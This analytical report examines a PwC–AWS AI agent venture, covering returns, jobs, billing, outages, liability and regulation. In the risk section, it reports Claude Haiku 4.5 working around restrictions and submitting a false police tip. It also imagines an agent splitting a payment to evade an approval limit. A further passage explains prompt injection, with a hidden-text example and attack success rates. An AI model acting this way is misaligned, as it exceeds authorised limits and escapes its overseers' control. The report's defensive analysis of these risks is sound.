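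This explanation has better evidence than most of the others. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the "high performers" (the 6% with the largest gains) had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of everyone else.

Organisations that had redesigned their work were much more likely to see a large gain, but about five out of six of them didn't get one. About 68 of the 92 high performers had redesigned their work, as had about 357 of the other 1,429 respondents. So about 16% of those that had redesigned were high performers, against about 2% of those that hadn't.

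Success may also cause some of the redesign, since a company whose early agents made money has a good reason to redesign more of its work. High performers were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups gets around this problem. According to Harvard's D^3, all of them received AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that this group found 44% more uses for AI than the others. Nielsen puts the difference in revenue at 90%.

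This is probably the best evidence for PwC's view, because both groups had the same technology. The researchers assigned information, and each firm then decided what to do with it, so Nielsen isn't quite right to describe the study as a comparison between firms that redesigned their workflows and firms that only sped up individual tasks. The revenue figure should also be read with caution, because startups' revenues vary so much that a few very successful firms can move the average a long way.

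A bigger problem is that PwC's clients aren't startups. A drug maker has to retrain its staff, rewrite procedures that regulators inspect and connect systems that are decades old, while a company with 20 employees can reorganise itself in a week. This could mean large companies need a firm like PwC more than startups do, or that they gain less from redesign. We can't tell which from the experiment, but it does show that case studies alone can help, and these are much cheaper than a team of consultants.

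MIT Sloan describes research by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI helped programmers write code faster, but manual decisions held up the later stages. Complaints would be delayed in the same way if an agent prepared a file in ten minutes and it then waited four days for a signature. Similarly, chats at Alibaba went better when workers took over before a customer had become very frustrated, so the rule for handing a chat to a person may matter as much as the agent itself.

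Some of the other support is weak. IT Pro reports that Accenture also thinks changes to processes are lagging behind AI, but Accenture sells the same remedy as PwC. According to State of AI, PwC estimates that technology provides 20% of an initiative's value and redesigned work the other 80%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this split, because a redesigned process that depends on an agent may be worth nothing without it.

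PwC also doesn't apply the argument for redesign to everything it sells. It promises buyers of its complaint toolkit "little or no disruption to your business processes", and claims the 80% cut in processing time under those conditions. If that's true, some companies can make large gains without much redesign, and clients should ask PwC why their own processes need more.

Adding agents without redesigning the work is probably an important cause of weak returns. But redesign is the expensive part of a project, so the group's solution makes the cost problem worse. Whether a redesign pays off depends on how many cases the process handles. A $3 million redesign could easily be worthwhile for 50,000 complaints a year and a waste of money for 500.

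### Should companies measure the return on AI?

In Business Leader's *Forget AI ROI*, Colleen Aubrey, the AWS senior vice-president in charge of applied AI, says, "Don't try and measure the ROI [return on investment] of AI." She advises businesses to watch the measures they have always used, in more detail, and to expect AI to change them.

Part of this is sensible. You can't tell much about whether a company is better off by counting prompts or the hours employees think they have saved. The Alibaba experiment also supports looking at the whole business, because a study of only the agent's own chats would have missed the improvement in the other chats.

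An ordinary business measure can change for many reasons. Aubrey gives the example of Wells Vehicle Electronics, whose planners used an AWS agent to watch 20,000 products instead of 20 and cut inventory by 7% within weeks. Inventory also falls when sales are unexpectedly good or a supplier delivers late. Even if the agent caused the whole drop, the company needs to know whether it ran out of products more often and what the agent cost. Suppose the inventory was worth $10 million. A 7% cut frees $700,000 once, and if the company borrows at 8%, that saves it $56,000 a year in interest. If the agent costs $100,000 a year, the company may be losing money even though its inventory fell.

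Aubrey's advice is also hard to reconcile with the "measurable business results" that PwC promises from the new agreement. AWS doesn't follow the advice with its own money, since it tracks the revenue its partners bring in down to individual tagged databases.

Measuring the return is often practical. Alibaba did it in 17 days using a random draw. The drug maker could randomly choose half its complaint specialists to work with the agent for three months while the rest worked as before, then compare staff hours, reopened complaints and total costs, including the fees to PwC and AWS. It should randomize specialists rather than complaints. If each specialist handled some complaints with the agent and some without, the time saved on the first group would speed up work on the second, and the comparison would understate the benefit.

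With about 1,500 complaints in each group, the company would probably notice if the share of reopened complaints rose from 5% to 8%, but not if it rose from 5% to 6%. It would learn almost nothing about very rare errors, such as a missed report of serious harm, so it would need separate tests for those.

Keeping half the staff off the agent for three months costs the drug maker up to $375,000 if the agent saves $3 million a year, as in the invented contract. But the company finds out whether the agent saves that much before it has paid most of the $2 million for two years of managed services.

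## What happens to the people who do the work?

PwC's employees will be among the first affected, because the firm plans to use AWS's agents in its advisory, tax and managed services work. Dina reports that PwC is also using AWS tools to build clients' software faster. Neither firm seems to have said how many employees will work with the agents or which tasks the agents will do. In tax, one plausible task is collecting figures from dozens of client files and checking that they agree, which can take a first-year associate days.

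Audit isn't part of this plan, but PwC's auditors already have AI tools. PwC (2025) describes a chatbot for them that draws on the firm's own technical guidance.

### Fewer junior consultants, more engineers

Paul Griggs, PwC's US chief executive, said in August 2026 that the firm had hired fewer consultants and accountants this year than two years earlier. He expects this to continue as PwC recruits more data scientists and engineers, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. Griggs doesn't appear to have given any numbers. *PwC slashes 200 graduate roles amid UK slowdown* provides the closest thing to a US figure, a plan to cut entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years, which was described in internal documents that Business Insider obtained in 2025. Actual hiring may have differed from the plan.

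Several other numbers are available, but AI isn't the obvious cause of most of them:

| Staff | Change | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| US entry-level hires | Planned cut of almost a third over three years | AI and offshoring |
| UK entry-level hires | From 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025 | Slow economy |
| UK, Middle East and Channel Islands group | Down by more than 4,000, or almost 12%, in 2026 | Weak demand for consulting, especially in the Middle East |
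| Whole network | Down by 5,600 to about 365,000 in 2025 | Economic conditions |

Fortune (2025) reports that the UK firm attributed its lower intake to a wider slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making. Its chief said AI was "certainly reshaping roles", but that new tools and investment in skills were offsetting more serious disruption for now.

The drop of 4,000 comes from The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026), which describes it as a cut "across PwC". The figure fits the group that combines the UK, Middle East and Channel Islands firms, but not the whole network, where a 12% cut would be over 40,000 people. Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026) says that group's consulting revenue fell by about 10%, and its Middle East revenue by about 15% amid regional conflict. A firm that loses that much work would probably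 cut staff even if it didn't use agents.

PwC has also dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people over five years, according to TechFinitive's *AI hits jobs for consultants, graduates*. PwC's global chairman said AI hadn't caused the recent job cuts but might reduce graduate hiring in future, according to Briefly's *Graduate job roles under threat from AI, PwC boss says*, a short summary of an interview. The chairman also said PwC needed hundreds of AI engineers and was struggling to find them. Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Elevates Engineer Roles as AI Dominates Big Four Agenda* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the firm announced a career track for engineers and data scientists that runs from intern to partner.

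Other consultancies are changing in the same direction. Leading firms advertised almost four junior consulting jobs for every AI job in 2015, and fewer than one by 2025, according to Learning News. But that ratio would also have fallen if the firms had kept hiring as many juniors and added engineers, so it exaggerates how much graduates' job prospects have worsened.

### The joint venture between PwC US and PwC India

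In September 2026, PwC's US and Indian firms announced a joint venture that will combine PwC India's consulting business with PwC US's "acceleration centres" in India, offices that support the American firm's work. PwC India's audit, tax, transactions and government advisory work will stay outside the venture, according to Bar & Bench's *JSA acts on PwC India*. Ghosh (2026) says in *PwC India, US to Create 40,000-Strong Consulting Joint Venture* that the venture will start with around 40,000 employees, about a ninth of the PwC network.

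Those people already work in India, so the agreement doesn't move them. On paper, it mostly changes who has control. PwC US will hold most of the votes, while PwC India will run the business, including the centres that the American firm set up. Business Standard's *PwC US, PwC India form JV to combine advisory talent, capabilities* (2026) puts the deal's expected closing in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it, so the Intelligent Cloud Group will start work under the old arrangement.

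Over time the joint venture could move a lot of work to India. Ghosh says the two Indian operations have sometimes competed for the same jobs, and that combining them could make it easier for PwC firms elsewhere to use Indian staff. Umesh (2026) reports in *PwC US and PwC India form new JV to combine advisory operations* that the venture will also bring managed services together on a larger scale. Since running agents for clients is one of the new group's three tasks, some of the group's staff may well come from the venture, although neither announcement appears to link the two.

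This makes it harder to tell how AI is affecting PwC's American juniors. If a US office hires ten fewer graduates, agents or colleagues in Hyderabad may be doing the work they would have done. Management Consulted's *PwC Entry-Level Recruiting To Slow* gives both AI and offshoring as causes.

Indian employees could also lose their jobs to agents, and are arguably at greater risk, because the offshore centres do much of the routine work that is easiest to automate. In 2023, PwC expected to grow from over 50,000 people in India to 80,000 within five years, according to BW People. Ghosh now says the firm is focusing on AI-enabled managed services instead of simply using India for cheaper labour, and that PwC India already uses AI to reduce costs.

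### What agents do to hourly billing

A traditional consultancy is a pyramid. A few partners sell the projects, managers supervise them, and many juniors do most of the work. The firm charges clients much more for a junior's hour than it pays the junior, and much of the partners' profit comes from that difference.

In a hypothetical project, the firm charges $800 an hour for a partner, $400 for a manager and $200 for a junior. Managers cost the firm $150 an hour and juniors $80. Using agents costs $5,000 and cuts junior hours by three-quarters, but partners and managers spend somewhat longer checking the work.

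| | Hourly billing, no agents | Hourly billing, agents | Fixed fee, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner hours | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Manager hours | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Junior hours | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Client pays | $260,000 | $168,000 | $220,000 |
| Staff (excluding partners) and agents cost | $86,500 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Left for overheads and partners | $173,500 | $117,000 | $169,000 |

If the firm keeps billing by the hour, using agents cuts its partners' profit by about a third. If it charges a fixed fee of $220,000 instead, the client still pays 15% less than before and the partners lose almost nothing. So a consultancy that expects agents to work has a strong reason to stop billing by the hour.

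Griggs said in March that PwC would offer alternatives to hourly billing and turn some tax and consulting services into tools that clients could use "without a PwC person in the loop" (O'Bannon, 2026, *PwC CEO Says Partners Who Resist AI ‘Have No Place’*). Clients might pay for the tools through an annual subscription (Business Chief, *PwC’s CEO*).

The fixed fee may not stay at $220,000 for long. A rival with similar agents could charge $180,000 and still have $129,000 left, and clients would soon ask for that price. The firm could instead charge by result, say 20% of what the client saves in the first year. It would then earn $300,000 if the client saved $1.5 million, but only $100,000 if the client saved $500,000. The two sides would also have to agree on how to measure the saving.

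Both kinds of fee make juniors less attractive to employ. In the example, each extra junior hour earns the firm $120 under hourly billing but costs it $80 under a fixed fee.

Griggs is optimistic that AI will create growth, and that this growth will create demand for more people. That could happen, but the firm in the example would need four times as many projects to give its juniors as many hours as before.

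### How will juniors learn?

Junior consultants and accountants learn partly by doing dull work. An associate who has compared fifty sets of tax figures by hand has a fair idea of what a wrong one looks like. If agents do the comparing, the firm still needs people who can spot errors, but its new recruits get less practice at it.

PwC wants these recruits to advance faster than before. Jenn Kosar, its AI assurance leader, expects new hires to be doing today's manager-level work within three years, according to Management Consulted. Other employers are also asking more of junior staff. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, a study of job advertisements, found that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking.

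PwC is responding to the training problem largely with courses. *PwC US to train 85,000 staff in critical thinking* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the US firm will introduce a certificate in critical thinking and judgment for all its partners and staff. The training covers how to assess information that AI produces (Hindustan Times, *PwC US plans critical thinking and judgement certification for 85,000 employees*, 2026). PwC says a wider programme teaches 30 skills, half of them technical and half "human". New tax associates also learn the AI tools in groups. One of the people behind that training says that solving a problem in a room with five others brings in different perspectives (Bloomberg Law, *PwC Coaches New Tax Associates on AI Tools in US Training Effort*).

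The courses could teach people to check whether a source exists, which PwC needs after invented sources turned up in four of its reports. But noticing that a plausible tax figure is wrong takes knowledge of tax more than general critical thinking. PwC doesn't appear to have published evidence that trained staff catch more errors.

A firm could also preserve some of the old practice, for example by having juniors work through one case in five by hand before seeing the agent's answer. Their work would also serve as an independent check on the agent. But under a fixed fee, no client pays for the extra hours, so the practice would be easy to cut in a bad year.

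Hiring fewer juniors also leaves the firm with fewer people to promote to manager. Suppose it hires 900 juniors a year and 180 of them eventually become managers. If it cuts the intake to 600 and still needs 180 managers, 30% of juniors have to reach that level instead of 20%. This may be possible if fewer of them leave. The firm could also hire experienced people from its competitors, but that doesn't work if they have all cut their intakes too.

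### Tasks, posts and vacancies at client companies

AWS claims that PwC's complaint system saves the work of about 100 full-time staff, but that doesn't mean 100 people lost their jobs. A company can hand tasks to an agent and keep every position, or cut positions without dismissing anyone.

Suppose a drug maker has 30 complaint specialists and an agent takes over 40% of their work, equal to 12 full-time posts. The company could keep all 30 and have them investigate more complaints in depth, so the agent would replace tasks but no posts. It could dismiss 12 people, which local news outlets would probably report. Or it could stop replacing people who leave. If 15% leave each year, about 18 specialists remain after three years, and the company has cut about 12 posts without dismissing anyone.

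The last option, hiring fewer people, costs little, draws little attention and is probably the most tempting for managers. It hurts people who would otherwise have been hired, many of them young, and they never find out. Layoff counts will therefore miss much of the effect.

The redesign also affects the quality of the remaining jobs. PwC's Barometer classifies 22% of advertised jobs as ones in which AI does the basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people, and 52% as ones in which AI takes on the complex work. The first group is thriving, and the second is falling behind. A complaint specialist's job could end up in either group. If the agent looks up batch numbers and the specialist decides whether the patient was harmed, the specialist's expertise becomes more valuable. But if the specialist only has 20 seconds to approve each answer the agent proposes, the company will soon question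 whether it needs to pay for a specialist.

### Has AI reduced employment?

The best evidence suggests that employers have slowed the hiring of young people in some jobs that AI can partly do. It is less clear how much of the slowdown is due to AI, and there is little sign yet of widespread job losses among experienced staff.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the US, to track employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI models can do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated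 in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which is worrying because agents are designed to automate tasks.

The 13% comes from comparing occupations within the same firm over the same period. If a bank had a bad year and hired fewer people of every kind, that wouldn't count as an effect of AI. But the comparison can't rule out other causes that affected only the jobs exposed to AI. For example, technology companies hired too many developers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The result holds when the researchers leave out technology firms, which weakens this objection. Offshoring is harder to rule out, because software and customer service jobs are also among the easiest to move to India.

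*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) used CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, not from more people leaving. The drug maker's quiet option would produce the same pattern in national data. However, firms that advertise for AI staff may have been reorganising anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole fall.

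*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of both. They could rule out average effects larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the American results, because an average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers, and Danish employers may have behaved differently.

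In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

PwC's findings seem more encouraging. *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that AI-exposed entry-level roles in the US have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles have declined by 10%. But PwC counted job advertisements, and an employer can advertise a job without filling it. The period also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so advertisements could have doubled by 2022, then fallen by a third, and still be up by about 33% since 2019.

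Most of these studies, like the evidence on returns, cover chatbots and assistants rather than agents. Few companies had agents in production by mid-2025, when the ADP payroll records end. The effects of agents could be much larger, and we can't tell from these studies how soon they will appear.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. Employees in a companion survey expected a rise of 0.5%. A small average change could still include a complaints department that loses 12 of its 30 posts. Neither PwC nor AWS appears to have published a forecast of how the Intelligent Cloud Group will affect jobs at its clients, or a target for jobs in the group itself.

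## What can go wrong, and who answers for it?

The Intelligent Cloud Group is too new to have had a public failure. But in the past 14 months, PwC, AWS and the maker of one of the main models on Bedrock have all had the kinds of failures that the group's clients could suffer.

### Invented sources in PwC's reports

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines four reports that PwC's Middle East firm published between 2024 and 2026. The worst one promotes Citizen Pulse, a framework for collecting citizens' views of public services, and claims that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the US and Australia use it. None of the sources it cites supports this. Another report gives a figure of 13 million for China's public electric car charging points, but the source it cites gives 3.58 million. One web address contains a tag showing it came from ChatGPT.

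GPTZero sells software that detects AI writing and false citations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Its scores for how likely a text is to be AI-written are weak evidence. But anyone can look up a cited source, and the Financial Times confirmed the errors, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026).

GPTZero classifies four citations as fake, and they come from three reports, not four as Dina describes. The fourth report, a guide to agentic AI for executives, cites real articles that don't support its claims. That is arguably worse, because a reader who only checks that the articles exist will find nothing wrong.

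PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", International Accounting Bulletin reports. The citations were in marketing publications, and PwC Middle East is outside the group's five starting countries. Deloitte's Australian firm made a similar mistake in paid work for a government department, and gave the department a partial refund in October 2025, according to AB Magazine. Christopher Rudge, a researcher, knew the subject well enough to notice that the report credited a law professor with a book outside her field. He concluded that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", Fortune (2025) reports.

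Software can easily check that a source exists, but a person or another model has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. This second check is easier for the complaint agent, because most of its sources are the drug maker's own records. If the agent writes that a batch passed inspection on 3 May, ordinary software can compare the batch number, date and result with the factory's record. But it can't easily detect whether the agent left out a second inspection that the batch failed.

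False output can also spread. GPTZero shows three popular AI tools repeating false claims from one of the PwC reports, and an agent that searches the web could do the same.

### How Automated Reasoning checks work

As another defence against false output, PwC promised in 2024 to add Automated Reasoning checks to some of its products, including ones for call centres. PwC called them the first and only safeguard for generative AI that "helps prevent factual errors due to hallucinations". The checks wouldn't have caught the invented sources, because they test answers against a company's rules and don't verify that a cited book exists.

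The process has three steps:

1. The company uploads a policy. A language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts should review and correct.
2. When an agent produces an answer, a model translates the facts of the case and the answer into values for those variables.
3. A solver, a program that works by logic instead of prediction, tests the answer against the rules.

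Suppose the drug maker's policy is that a patient gets a free replacement pen if the old one jammed, it arrived no more than 30 days ago, and the patient has had fewer than two replacements this year. As a rule, this becomes

replacement ⇔ jammed ∧ (days ≤ 30) ∧ (earlier replacements < 2)

where ⇔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and".

| Known facts | Agent's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed, arrived 45 days ago | The patient gets a free pen | Contradicts the policy, because 45 is more than 30 |
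| Jammed, arrived 45 days ago | The patient doesn't get one | Follows from the policy |
| Jammed, arrived 20 days ago | The patient gets a free pen | Could be right, but depends on earlier replacements |

The last result is perhaps the most useful because it shows which fact is missing. The agent can then look up the number of earlier replacements before it answers. The company's software still has to handle each result, for example by blocking the answer, prompting the model to try again or calling a person.

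The solver's logic is reliable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the company extended the limit to 60 days and nobody updated the document, the check will enforce the old policy. If the agent looked up another patient's delivery, the check will use the wrong date. A model can also make mistakes when it translates ordinary language into variables. AWS has advertised accuracy of "up to 99%", which would still mean at least 100 wrong results in 10,000. The check also covers only what the rules cover. If the agent also tells the patient to inject the missing half dose immediately, which could be dangerous, no rule about replacement pens will stop it.

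### Actions nobody authorised

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that nobody had asked for, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

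In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task.

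This happened in testing and internal use, and Haiku 4.5 is an older, small model. But companies buy agents partly for their persistence. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the re:Invent audience that agents are flexible because "they're instructed with intentions and goals", Kelly reports. An agent whose goal is to settle an invoice might find that it can't approve an extra $800 but can approve two payments of $400.

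Telling the agent not to split payments helps, but it isn't enough, because the model may not follow the instruction. A company also needs limits outside the model, starting with narrow permissions. If the payment system adds up everything paid on an order and refuses to go above the approved total, splitting a payment won't get around the limit. AgentCore and AWS's other tools can give each agent its own permissions, but somebody has to choose them well, paying particular attention to combinations. An agent that can both add suppliers and pay them could pay one that doesn't exist. Accountants have long given these two jobs to different employees for the same reason.

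Human approval works better if the approver sees the action itself rather than the agent's description. "Pay $800 to the account ending 2231", taken from the payment system, is much easier to judge than "resolve the outstanding difference". The approval should also cover only that payment, so the agent needs new approval if it changes the amount or the account.

Logs can help people find out what happened if the agent can't alter them and somebody reads them. The false tip went in on 18 July, and the Philadelphia police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. A drug maker that took that long to notice a missed report of patient harm could be in serious trouble with its regulator.

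A guardrail can act sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This guardrail is a trained classifier, so it can make mistakes, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the complaint agent takes 20,000 actions a month and 10 of them are harmful. A guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 209 alarms, of which 9 are real. Staff who see 200 false alarms a month may well start dismissing alarms without checking them.

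### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text hidden in a document, message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Someone could email the drug maker a complaint about a jammed pen and add, in white text on a white background, a request to forward the last 50 complaints to an outside address. A specialist wouldn't see the request, but the model would. Because the model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart.

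Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks through a large public competition. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, which suggests that none of these organisations considers the problem solved.

The best models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In 129 scenarios with agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026).

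A 2% rate can still be too high. If an attacker makes 15 attempts against each of 50 companies that use similar agents, and has an independent 2% chance of getting into each company, the chance of getting into at least one is 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

The success rate of attacks also depends on the system a model runs in. VentureBeat compares results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Even with safeguards, attackers got through within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap between the two settings is a good reason for PwC to test each client's system separately.

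The programmer Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an agent that had withstood 6,000 attacks. He says a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If future attacks resembled those 6,000, the rule of thumb used earlier for the invoice pilot would put their success rate below 0.05%, but a skilled attacker will look for one that's different.

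The safest approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do. The hidden request to forward complaints is harmless if the agent that reads outside emails can't send anything outside the company. The drug maker could also have one agent with no tools read the email and fill in a form, and have a second agent work only from that form. A serial number field that accepts only digits can't carry an instruction, but a free-text description of the fault still can, so the form reduces the risk without removing it.

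An employee can deliberately misuse an agent, and resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent that. Before extra safeguards were added, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested as an agent. Permissions matter for this risk too.

### When the cloud fails

An agent on AWS stops if the AWS services it depends on stop. Three recent failures hit the same region, a heavily used group of data centres in northern Virginia. According to AWS, a timing fault between automated processes in October 2025 left an empty entry in the address system for one of its databases, and the software meant to repair the entry failed to do so. In May 2026, servers overheated after a cooling failure, CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By 'Thermal Event'* reports, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to halt trading, according to The Stack. outages.live's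 *AWS* (2026) records that the region had connection problems on 15 November 2026, two weeks before PwC announced the new group, and that these also affected an AWS service companies use to sign in. Sign-in failures are a particular problem because they can lock out the engineers needed to fix other faults.

Other suppliers have similar problems. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes a Microsoft failure in November that lasted over 24 hours and a six-hour one in October at Google's London site, where a damaged underground cable cut the power. The London failure affected HSBC, Lloyds and other companies. Most of the year's outages came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, but in March drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Moving to another cloud therefore wouldn't solve the problem, though running in a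 second AWS region would help with many local failures.

How much an outage matters depends on the work the agent does. Suppose the drug maker has cut its complaint specialists from 30 to 18 because an agent does 40% of the work. If the agent stops for a day and the specialists can still access the records, they can handle about 29 of that day's 48 complaints by hand. The backlog of 19 is manageable as long as somebody picks out the reports of harm first. But a bank whose agents check every payment for fraud might have to stop payments or let them through unchecked.

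The manual fallback also weakens over time, because staff forget how to do work they no longer do. The drug maker could practise working manually for a day once or twice a year. It should also ask what PwC would do if AWS failed across a whole region, since many of the group's clients might then need PwC's engineers at once.

### Who pays for a mistake?

The drug maker answers to its patients and regulators, whoever built the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

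Whether the drug maker can recover its losses from its suppliers depends mostly on its contracts with them. The group's contract terms are not public, but limits on liability are standard in this kind of work. AWS's standard customer agreement limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the service involved in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits. Consultancies often limit their liability to their fees or a multiple of them. Large clients can negotiate better terms with both.

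Take the invented three-year contract from earlier, under which the drug maker pays PwC $1 million a year to run the agent and AWS $60,000 a year for AI models. Suppose the agent closes 40 complaints about one faulty batch as a known issue. The company notices two months late, and the recall costs an extra $20 million. Everybody had a part in this:

| Party | Its part in the mistake | Most it might owe |
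|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | Supplied an outdated list of known issues and agreed to automatic closing | Bears whatever the others don't pay |
| PwC | Designed the automatic closing and didn't test it on this fault | $1 million, if the limit is one year's fees |
| AWS | Ran the model, and its services worked as described | Probably nothing, and $60,000 at most under the standard terms |
| Model maker | Its model misread the complaints | Probably nothing, if its terms don't promise accuracy |

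On these assumptions, the drug maker bears at least $19 million of the loss, even if it can prove that PwC was careless. It would have to prove this from logs that PwC may control. AWS describes security as a shared responsibility, in which AWS protects its infrastructure and the customer protects what it builds there. So if PwC gives an agent too many permissions in the client's account, AWS will treat that as the client's responsibility, and the client will have to seek compensation from PwC.

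The client's options also depend on who holds the AWS account. If the client holds it, the client has separate contracts with PwC and AWS, and each company can blame the other. If PwC holds the account and resells the service, the client can normally bring its whole claim to PwC. A client that can't get a much higher overall liability limit could ask for one that covers only a few specific failures, such as missed harm reports, and for a short deadline for PwC to report any incident.

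The law sometimes restricts these limits. In the UK, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Contracts between the drug maker and its suppliers don't bind an injured patient. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't help the drug maker recover the cost of its recall.

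### Banks and their suppliers

Banking is one of the group's first industries, and regulators in the US, the UK and the EU all hold a bank responsible for work it gives to outside suppliers.

| | Main rules | What the bank has to do | Power over suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Guidance from three federal regulators (2023) | Assess a supplier before signing, set out duties in the contract, keep monitoring | Regulators can examine some services that suppliers perform for banks |
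| UK | Rules on outsourcing and operational resilience | Decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and stay within that limit | The Treasury can place critical suppliers under direct supervision |
| EU | Digital Operational Resilience Act (applies since January 2025) | Keep a register of technology suppliers, secure rights to audit them, plan how to leave | EU supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly |

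The American guidance isn't binding in the way the EU's act is, but bank examiners use it. In November 2025 the EU's supervisors named AWS's European company among the first 19 critical suppliers. PwC wasn't on the list, so for now a German bank would itself have to do most of the supervising of PwC.

The British limits on disruption could be the hardest to meet. Suppose a bank decides its customers can go without payments for at most four hours. A six-hour failure like the one at Google's London site would exceed that limit, even if the original cause was a cable that neither the bank nor Google owned. So the bank would need a way to run payments without its agents, and it can't pass that duty to PwC.

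These rules also give a bank bargaining power, because PwC and AWS can't easily refuse audit rights, access to logs or a tested exit plan if the bank isn't allowed to sign a contract without them.

### Drug makers and healthcare providers

A drug maker also keeps its legal duties when it hires a contractor. In the US and the EU, it generally has 15 days to report a serious side effect, although the exact rules differ. Under EU guidance, the 15 days start when the company or its contractor has the minimum information for a report. If PwC's managed service receives the nurse's email on a Friday and the agent files it under "packaging", the 15 days have still started.

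American rules on electronic records require an audit trail that shows who created or changed a record and when. An agent should therefore have its own identity in the quality system. If it used a specialist's login, the record would falsely show that the specialist had made the decision.

European regulators have considered going further. In July 2025 they published draft manufacturing rules on AI, under which drug makers shouldn't use generative AI in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other applications, qualified staff would have to take responsibility for the output. Under rules like these, an agent could probably still draft follow-up questions, but PwC would have a hard time defending letting it automatically close cases involving anything more serious than a crushed box.

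US hospitals and health insurers must also protect patient data under the privacy law HIPAA. PwC and AWS would both normally have to sign an agreement before handling this data for them. Most of the duties described so far fall on the client alone, but under HIPAA regulators can penalise suppliers directly for some violations.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Both dates fall within PwC and AWS's three-year agreement, so agents the group builds now may have to meet these duties before the agreement ends.

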